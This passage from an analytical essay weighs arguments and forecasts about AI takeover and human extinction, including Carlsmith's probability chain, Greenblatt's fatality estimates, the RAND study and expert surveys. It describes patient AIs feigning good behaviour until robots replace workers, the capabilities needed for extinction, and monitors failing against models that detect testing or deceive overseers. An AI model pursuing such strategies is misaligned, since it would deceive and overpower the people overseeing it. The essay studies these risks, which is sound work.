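Richards and colleagues argue mainly that AI depends on human industry. People mine and ship the metals, build the chip factories and power stations, and lay the internet cables. A superintelligence could regard us as superfluous only if machines did all of this. They expect that to take a long time, because robots can't be copied almost instantly as software can. Until then, they argue, an AI would look after us as we would look after plants that make our oxygen.

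That is a strong reason for an AI not to kill us yet, but a much weaker reason to think it couldn't rule us. Medieval kings depended on peasants for food and still ruled them. Dependence therefore weakens premise 5 more than premise 4, and only for as long as the AI needs us.

An AI's dependence on human workers gives people some power, since workers could refuse to maintain the data centres. But they would have to know they were in a conflict, and a patient AI could avoid starting one. It could pay its workers well, behave impeccably and encourage investment in robots. Companies already want to automate their factories, so they might need little encouragement. Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional AI, Sable, keeps people alive until machines can run the economy. If an AI would wait like this, its dependence on us delays our defeat but doesn't make it much less likely, unless we use the extra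 time to find out what the AI wants.

### Rival AI systems

There might be several superintelligences that restrain one another. Thompson, who modeled an AI that taxes people instead of robbing them, also considers this case. He assumes that each AI can take whatever it likes from the people in its own area but can't rob its rivals. People who lose everything can move part of their productive capacity to an area where the local AI takes less, so a patient AI will take less to keep them from leaving.

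Thompson finds some protection even against an AI that has only one opportunity to take what people make. People can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. It will pay if

β ≥ I/E

Here E is the value to the AI of buying the goods, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is the value of a payoff after the delay as a fraction of its value now. If E is 50 and I is 20, the AI will pay as long as the delay reduces the value of buying by no more than 60%. The worst outcome in Thompson's model occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI gives little weight to future payoffs.

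Like the tax, these protections last only while our work is worth what it costs to keep us alive. Thompson thinks our work could be worth that much even if the AI is better than us at everything, because the AI would have better uses for its time than mining zinc. But horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, and their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. There are now far fewer of them.

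Rivals reduce the chance that any single AI defeats humanity, provided that they don't cooperate against us. The agents in the July attack did cooperate, though nearly all were copies of one model. But having several superintelligences could also make mass death more likely. If AI systems are racing to build up industry, one that slows down to protect people may lose. And the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from killing a great many people.

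### Losing control without a fight

Humanity could also lose its say over the future without any AI defeating it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need us as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to care what we want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has to worry about a general strike, but it would have much less to worry about if that revenue came from a few AI companies. Some governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens for the same reason.

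This could happen without anyone planning it. A firm might replace its staff with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry might let an AI write its regulations because the AI writes them better. Each decision may be legal, popular and sensible on its own. Critch and Tsimerman's story of the machine economy, in which people eventually starve, is an extreme version of this process.

Gradual disempowerment could lead to one kind of existential catastrophe even if premises 3 and 4 are false, because it doesn't require any AI to seek power or be able to win a war. Refuting premise 4 therefore doesn't show that humanity will keep control, though people often mistakenly think it does. The checkpoints argument also helps less here, since people would reach each checkpoint and approve of what they found.

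If people lost control to AI slowly, they would still have votes, property and courts for much of that time. They could use these to tax machines, distribute shares in AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. The main disagreement is about whether legal rights would last once people had nothing to bargain with. If those rights lasted, most people could live comfortably without working, but otherwise their survival would depend on institutions continuing to support people they no longer needed. Neither outcome is extinction without a further step, so a slow loss of control does little to support the claim that everyone will die.

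### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, led a 2025 study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill us and asked only whether it could kill every human being, so the collapse of civilisation didn't count.

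Vermeer's team examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They did not find nuclear war a plausible extinction threat, because even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive and might rebuild the species. They also ruled out ordinary global warming, because people could move towards the poles. However, they concluded that engineered disease was a plausible extinction threat, and that the deliberate release of far more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. They thought that extinction by any of these means would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident.

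An attacker trying to kill everyone would have the most difficulty with the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000 alive, the attacker would have to kill all but about one person in every two million. Many communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so they would be harder to reach than the first victims.

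The team identified four things an AI would need:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people after society had begun to collapse

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

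This is the most careful answer to "But how?" so far, and it counts strongly against the idea that an AI could easily win by exterminating us. It is much less informative about what would happen after the AI had won. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, replies that an AI in permanent control would have no need to hurry. People who escaped a plague in a remote valley could not then hide for thousands of years from an AI that controlled the planet.

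The first item on RAND's list, an objective of causing extinction, is doubtful for the same reason. An AI needs that objective if it has to hunt down survivors while people are still resisting, but an AI that has already won might kill everyone without it. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

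### Why a victorious AI might kill us or spare us

In a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares explained why he expects an AI that is indifferent to people to kill them. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. The sun contains vastly more, but that wouldn't protect us, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with machines to collect its light. An AI that didn't care about us could also use both sources, along with anything else that was worth more than the effort of taking it.

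He also thinks it would regard us as a threat and see no reason to leave us able to oppose it, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first.

An AI's desire to remove a threat would explain mass death much better than it would explain extinction. The AI could prevent people from building a rival by controlling chip factories and data centres, though it might find killing most of us more reliable. It would gain almost nothing by hunting the last few thousand people in the mountains, since they couldn't make advanced chips. Its demand for resources would explain extinction better, because an industry that consumed the sunlight or the oceans would kill the people in the mountains as well.

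Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the July attack, accepts that the argument from industry holds for an AI with no reason at all to keep us alive. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he disputes that an AI would have no such reason. He estimates that sparing people would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain in space. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough for the AI to spare us, although it could do so by putting us in a shelter and destroying the rest of the biosphere.

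The AI might prefer to spare humans because training had given it some slight regard for us. It might also expect someone else, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing us. Greenblatt also includes more exotic deals, in which agents that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do.

He lists several ways in which a slight preference could fail to save us. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or it might be racing against other AIs. It might also never get round to something it cared about so little, just as people and organisations neglect very low priorities even when they are cheap.

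The small share of resources needed to spare humanity is also less reassuring than it seems, because a billionth of everything within an AI's reach could still be an enormous amount. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value if it kills a person and gains 1,000 from using a star. That AI would give up at most 8 million stars to spare 8 billion people. A galaxy like ours has about 100 billion stars, so the AI would let us die rather than lose even a ten-thousandth of one galaxy. An AI that instead cared about what share of its resources it gave up, like a person who gives 1% of their income to charity whatever they earn, could easily spare us. Greenblatt's argument works much better for the second kind of AI, and nobody knows which kind training would produce.

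### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, and that the takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he arrived at the numbers.

He starts with industry. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. That gives

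85% × 80% = 68%

or about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and saves most people from being killed by industry. He also gives a 30% chance to a much larger motive, which would overcome most of the obstacles, so he reduces the 20% to 15%. The chance that people are safe from industry then rises to about 72%, leaving 28%. He lowers this to 25% because some AIs might not want rapid expansion at all. In his estimate, that 25% chance of very many deaths includes a 15% chance of extinction.

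He then adds the deaths caused by the takeover itself and by an AI that actively aims to kill people, perhaps because training gave it some strange goal concerning humans.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths short of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| An AI that wants people dead | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
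| The takeover, if industry hasn't killed everyone | 5% | Included in an average of 25% of people killed |

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

The 85% matters more than any other number in this calculation. The commenter who imagined the trade between people and stars would put the chance that the AI cares even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. If we use that figure and keep the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning, the chance that people are safe from industry falls from about 72% to about 10%. If the chance of extinction then rises in proportion, industry alone would cause extinction about half the time.

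The commenter gives only a 1% chance to the AI caring about people because of its training. If developers had made an AI care about actual people, the commenter argues, it probably wouldn't have taken over, and a partial success would be more likely to produce an AI that simulates people who praise it. The 1% seems too low, because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing in which people's lives matter, and Greenblatt's argument requires only that a trace of that concern survive. But his 85% seems too high to rely on, since it depends partly on aliens and on deals between agents that can't communicate. Extinction after a takeover is probably best treated as a serious possibility, and any estimate close to 0 or 100% as suspect.

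### Disempowerment, mass death and extinction

People often give a single probability for AI defeating humanity and everyone dying, as if they were the same event. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who worked on gradual disempowerment writes that humanity "could be completely disempowered and go extinct", either quickly or gradually, and that "such an outcome" could be more likely than not. We can't tell from this single estimate how much of the probability is for futures in which people lose control but survive.

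Philosophers do this too. Swoboda and colleagues complain that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They then propose to understand existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction, because most of the discussion is about extinction. That would exclude the permanent disempowerment of people who survive. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) is more careful, noting that "some but not all global catastrophes" would lead to extinction.

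The error is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a reader thinks AI has a 20% chance of taking over and accepts Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow.

| Outcome | If AI takes over | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control | 100% | 20% |
| Average share of people who die | About 50% | About 10% |
| Extinction | About 25% | About 5% |

This reader could truthfully tell a journalist that the danger from AI is 20%, 10% or 5%, depending on which outcome they mean. A headline about AI killing everyone should use the 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put a number close to 100% in every row of the middle column, so switching between outcomes changes their estimate little. Anyone who agrees with them about takeover but not about its aftermath has to distinguish between the outcomes.

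The second row is the average share of people killed, which isn't the probability of mass death either. An average of half the population could mean that half of us are certain to die, or that there is a 50% chance everyone dies. Greenblatt expects something in between. A commenter on Soares's post does estimate a probability, putting the chance of a takeover killing billions of people nearer 50% than 99%. That estimate doesn't cover whether anybody would survive.

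Gradual disempowerment would increase the probability in the first row, and perhaps only that one. Greenblatt's figures don't cover all of it, because he excludes cases where AI systems acquire power by paying people for it and mostly honor the deal. If the reader thinks there is another 10% chance that people give up control in that way and live comfortably, the first row rises to 30% overall and the others don't change.

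Greenblatt doubts that these distinctions should change what most people do, since a takeover that spared everyone would still deprive humanity of its future. He is right that they make little difference to whether we should try to prevent a takeover, but they matter more when we choose other precautions. Well-stocked shelters in remote places might save the species from a plague released during a takeover, which would lower the figure in the third row. Shelters would barely change the second figure and would not change the first.

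## Combine the premises into a probability

AI causes extinction by the route in this argument only if all five premises are true. We can therefore estimate the chance by multiplying:

P(extinction) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4)

The bar again means "given", so each figure after the first is the chance that a premise holds if all the earlier ones are true.

The default-destructive assumption concerns only the last four figures, because the first is the probability that somebody builds a superintelligence soon. For extinction to be more likely than not once somebody builds one, the product of those four must be above 50%. If they are all equal, each has to be above 84%. For a 90% chance of extinction, each has to be about 97%.

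### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant it to have. He considered systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

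| Carlsmith's premise | Chance, given those above | Product so far | Closest premise here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 1 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 1 and part of 2 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 2 |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 3 |
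| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 4 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None |

Carlsmith's premises only roughly match the five premises here. His first is easier to satisfy than premise 1, because the systems it describes could fall well short of superintelligence. His second is partly about whether AI will have goals. He gives it a 20% chance of being false, mostly because companies might be able to do nearly everything they want with specialised systems that don't plan.

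The biggest difference is at the end, because none of Carlsmith's premises is that everyone dies. The shorter list of claims that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) draws from his argument also ends with disempowerment and existential catastrophe rather than extinction. To estimate the chance of extinction from his figures, we have to replace the 95% with the chance that nobody survives a takeover. With Greenblatt's guess of about 25%, the total falls from 5.1% to 1.4%.

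Carlsmith's original figures imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if people are able to build such systems and have strong reasons to do so (5.1% divided by 52%). That makes catastrophe a serious possibility in that situation, but far from the default. In May 2022 he added a note that raised his total to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises.

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked others to review his report, and twelve of them published figures. Six gave totals of 2% or less, and the other six gave 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30%, 65% and more than 77%. Soares gave the highest, and wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he agreed the risk was at least 5% but thought that number "much too low". Thorstad gave the lowest, with figures that multiply to about 0.00002%, or one in five million.

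These reviewers disagreed less about how capable AI would become than about almost everything else. Thorstad gave a 75% chance that dangerous systems would be feasible by 2070, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, gave 77%. But Kokotajlo, whose total was 65%, gave a 75% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, while Thorstad gave 0.1%.

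### How much the answer moves

A product of six figures changes a great deal when each of them changes a little.

| Chance given to each of six premises | Chance that all six are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

Someone who calls every premise "quite likely" could mean the probabilities in any of the last three rows. Carlsmith's total is also sensitive to the exact figures. Lowering each of his figures by ten percentage points reduces the total to 1.6%, and raising each by ten (the last can only rise by five) increases it to about 13%. When he tried low and high values he found believable, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

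The lowest figures are worth the most effort. Raising one of Carlsmith's 40% figures to 50% would increase the total by a quarter, while raising his last premise to 100% would increase it by only a twentieth.

### The complaint about long chains

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making something look improbable by dividing it into many steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, and calculated that a 50% chance at each gave him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But a candidate who had survived four stages would have been much stronger than Trump looked in 2015, so 50% was probably too low for the fifth.

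Carlsmith discusses this mistake and two others. It is hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for instance, people have probably ignored many warnings, and we should expect them to handle the next stage badly too. Someone who forgot this and gave disempowerment a probability of 10% instead of 40% would cut the total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

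People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If I divide a routine train journey into ten steps and refuse to go above 90% for any of them, I get at most a 35% chance of arriving. A conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, Carlsmith mentions that someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't quite fit his premises.

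Other people's answers show signs of these problems. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall chance at 65%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment gave Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events a year or so ahead. Their combined figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their combined estimate of the chance that all six were true was 1%. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since multiplying typical answers doesn't always give the typical product. When asked a more direct question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrives by 2070, and a 40% chance that it arrives by then. Together these figures imply at least a 2.4% chance of catastrophe, although over a much longer period.

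The reply to Yudkowsky is that a short argument can leave out steps that still have to happen. Someone who goes straight to "AI will probably kill us" may not have asked whether anyone would survive a takeover, and if Greenblatt is right, that omission could make their estimate four times too high. Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions.

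The best check is to repeat the calculation with different numbers of premises. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only slightly reassuring, because he tried to keep his answers consistent and, as he admits, was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. A reader who hasn't yet settled on a probability could learn more by doing the shorter version first.

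### Counting the ways to survive

Soares also complained that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on many things going wrong, when survival might depend on many things going right. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from survival instead. They list four ways in which humanity could come through:

- Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
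- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of all four failing is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where a single head means humanity survives.

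| Chance that each way fails | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 66% |

The chance of destruction varies far more across the rows of this table than the chance of survival. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. A preprint of the paper mistakenly describes the optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's. Their chances of survival are 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, which differ by a factor of about three.

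Cappelen and colleagues use the method to argue that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5%, you must be more than 75% confident that good goals or good oversight would save us in the remaining cases. They think few people have good reason to be that confident, because each way of surviving faces serious difficulties. For example, a ban would require countries to cooperate even though each would gain by breaking it.

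Cappelen and colleagues' 5% isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They count near-extinction and a loss of meaningful choice as failures to survive, and they consider the next few thousand years. Small risks add up over that time. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year becomes a 63% chance over a thousand years. They use this kind of reasoning to argue that oversight will eventually fail. But the yearly risk might not stay constant. If it began at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. They answer that new AI abilities would keep arriving before the methods to control them, so there would be repeated periods of danger. Those periods might get safer with practice, but that depends on future engineering and can't be worked out from their arithmetic.

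### Why the two methods feel so different

The two methods are mathematically equivalent if they cover the same events, because each way to survive is a way for some premise to be false. Carlsmith restated his six premises as six ways of avoiding catastrophe, and again found a 95% chance of avoiding it.

People's intuitions about the risk can change with how the argument is framed. A cautious reader might give any speculative claim about AI a 30% chance. For Carlsmith's six premises, this reader multiplies the six chances together and gets 0.07%. For the four ways to survive, the reader gives each a 30% chance of working, so each has a 70% chance of failing, and the chance of destruction comes out at 24%. The reader is equally sceptical in both cases, but the estimates differ because doubting the premises lowers the estimated risk while doubting the ways to survive raises it.

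Cappelen and colleagues see this as an advantage because it requires sceptics of AI risk to explain how we will survive. A reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), observes that the debate usually starts by assuming that humanity will survive, while the method of Cappelen and colleagues starts by assuming destruction. Neither assumption is evidence, but explaining how we could survive is a useful exercise for anyone who has only criticised stories of disaster.

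We can detect the problem by asking each question both ways. If I give "developers will make AI safe enough" 30% and "developers will fail to make AI safe enough" 40%, the two add up to only 70%, and my answer will depend on which one I use. I have to decide where the missing 30% belongs before I multiply anything.

The number of ways to survive also affects the result, so a pessimist can raise the estimated risk by leaving some out, just as an optimist can lower it by adding premises. Adding a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance of working, lowers the risk in the middle row from 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues mention some candidates, including several hostile AI systems that hold one another in check, but treat most of them as special cases of the four. This is reasonable as long as the reader remembers to include them in those four.

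### When failures share a cause

As with the five checkpoints, both calculations give badly wrong results if we treat related events as independent. Suppose a company uses two safeguards to catch dangerous models. One monitors a model's internal activity, the other monitors its behavior, and each misses 10% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of dangerous models get past both.

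Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a model detecting that it is being tested. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, both safeguards miss the same 50 for this reason. Each safeguard also misses 50 of the other 950, and about three of these are missed by both. Together the safeguards miss about 53 models, or 5%, which is five times as many as before. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness could not reduce the number below 50.

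The correct calculation uses the chance that the second safeguard fails when the first already has, which is 53% here rather than 10%. Cappelen and colleagues ask for conditional chances like this, so a reader has to estimate each one assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed. If AI has bad goals because it deceived the people who trained it, it may well deceive the people who oversee it too. Raising the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 80% for this reason raises the total in their middle case from 6.25% to 10%.

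Premises can depend on one another. Suppose a reader thinks two pictures of AI are equally likely. In one, AI is a new kind of agent that people can barely control, and each of six premises independently has a 90% chance of being true. In the other, AI is an ordinary tool, and each premise has a 10% chance. Considered alone, each premise then has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 1.6%. But all six premises are true 53% of the time under the first picture and almost never under the second, so the probability that all six are true is about 27%.

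Carlsmith's conditional figures account for this. If the first premise is true, the reader should strongly suspect that the first picture is right, and so give the second premise 82%. The third gets 89%, and the rest get about 90% each. The 27% is much higher than the chance of getting six heads in a row, but that is no reason to distrust it.

Dependence can also reduce the danger, because when one way of surviving fails visibly, another may become more likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety method stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI that the method can't stop destroys humanity. If the method had failed in 2030, the disaster might have led to a ban. They suggest that safety researchers should try to prevent accidents but also prepare to use them to win support for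 a ban.

### What forecasters and researchers say

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists for their probabilities, had them argue in teams, and let them revise their answers. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. So both groups thought such a disaster would probably leave at least 5,000 survivors.

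In autumn 2023 Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. Rendall and colleagues call the 2,778 participants "leading experts". They are leading experts on how to build AI, but the survey didn't require them to know anything about how societies collapse. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that this wording promotes worry about extinction. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that it used four versions of the question and got similar answers, apart from one median of 10%.

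The version that produced 10% asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This is one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than AI causing the outcome in any way, which got 5%. Different people answered the two versions, but the most likely explanation is the same as for the Californian earthquake, that naming a cause makes the result easier to imagine. The survey's forecasts of progress were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but not to be able to take over every occupation until 2116.

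The newest large forecast, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), comes from a panel that the institute consults regularly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

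| Median expert's chance of such a disaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round, in which the panel included 277 experts. Of these, 97 worked at policy think tanks, and the rest were computer scientists, economists and people in industry.

These figures are useful because the two scenarios separate how fast AI improves from how dangerous that would be. If these are the only two possibilities, a reader who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets a total of 4% by 2100. A reader who raises that chance to 60% because of AI's mathematical results in 2026 gets about 7%, with the 10% risk under rapid progress unchanged. The attack on Hugging Face, which came a month after the panel answered, might be a reason to change the 10% itself. The 10% is the chance that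 at least a tenth of humanity dies, so the chance of extinction must be lower.

People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on the subject gave a median of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One participant put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. These participants have probably thought harder about the question than most researchers. But they chose their careers because they were worried, and the organisers invited them for the same reason, so we can't infer from their median what an unselected group would conclude after equal thought.

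Other surveys didn't collect probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of researchers' free-text answers and finds that extinction was not their main worry. This is compatible with a median of 5%, since most people worry more about things that are already happening. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which a person could favour whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

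### How far such figures count

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that probabilities of doom have no data behind them and make a wild claim sound authoritative. The article's main example is Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Shendruk is right that nobody calculated these numbers from past cases, as an insurer would. They express how confident somebody is. They can still be informative, like a doctor's guess about a rare illness, but how informative depends on what the person knows and how accurate their earlier guesses were.

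Superforecasters earned their good records on short-term questions, and their record on AI is worse. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. It happened in July 2025. The tournament's low figures therefore deserve less weight where they depended on slow progress, but this error doesn't show that the participants were equally wrong about what a powerful AI would do.

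We will also learn very little from waiting. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100, somebody who gave extinction a 0.4% chance will have given survival 99.6%, and somebody who gave extinction 20% will have given survival 80%. Survival would therefore favour the first forecast by a ratio of only about 1.25.

Many researchers estimate the probability of extinction without having thought about the argument for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, on which premise 3 usually rests. It also found that experts tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, which is close to the two pictures in the example above. A median of 5% may therefore be close to hardly anyone's own estimate, and it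 doesn't show that the experts considered five premises and multiplied their probabilities.

I think the surveys are good evidence that informed people don't regard the danger as negligible, but weak evidence for any particular number. They also don't support the claim that extinction is the default. None of the medians reaches 50%, including the one from people who work on the problem, and the higher ones cover disempowerment as well as extinction. A defender of the claim can fairly answer that most of the medians include futures without superintelligence, in which the danger would be much smaller. The panel's rapid scenario comes closest to excluding those futures, and its median was 10% for an event much less severe than extinction.

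Discussion doesn't seem to bring the estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which worried forecasters and sceptics discussed their differences at length. They began about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither side moved much. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they could find was expected to narrow the gap by only about one point, even though both sides agreed the answer should matter. They were much closer on the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction.

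## Check what a complete argument would have to contain

If worried forecasters and sceptics can talk at length without changing their minds, we need to know which claims they disagree about. A complete argument would have to support those claims.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied what guests said about AI in almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's views into conclusions and premises, including premises left unstated, and a third model settled the differences. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions.

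The researchers then paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both. For those pairs, they looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
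|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The two columns would match if people disagreed about every type of premise equally often. They disagree much less than that about what AI can do now, and much more about what it will do and what would cause what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether friendly AI systems could help us recover from a catastrophic failure.

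The two sides also tend to address different premises, so both could be right. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people, which concerns premise 2. Optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which concerns premise 1.

These percentages describe one podcast, and a guest who drew many conclusions appears in many pairs. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which is good evidence that the models extracted the arguments accurately. But the percentages also depend on which premises the models classified as conflicting. Still, Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration between worried forecasters and sceptics used a completely different method and also found that the two sides disagreed mainly about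 causes and forecasts.

### Six requirements

A complete argument from present AI systems to human extinction would contain:

1. a fixed outcome and date
2. every premise, stated openly
3. evidence for each premise
4. a reason to think that findings about present systems carry over to far stronger ones
5. an account of what people would do to prevent the outcome
6. observations that would count against the argument

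A probability means little without a specified outcome and date. Otherwise, a speaker can weaken the claim from "everyone dies" to "things go badly", or postpone the deadline whenever it passes.

One way to find missing premises is to ask whether somebody could accept all the stated ones and still reject the conclusion. For example, they might agree that a superintelligence would have strange goals and win any conflict, but think that it would leave some people alive. The argument then needs another premise to rule this out. Such gaps are common. Across all the podcast's discussions of AI risk, 76% of conclusions relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated.

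Each premise also needs its own evidence, and a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. Someone who gives ten examples of AI's capabilities and then concludes that it will kill us has given evidence only for the premise about capabilities.

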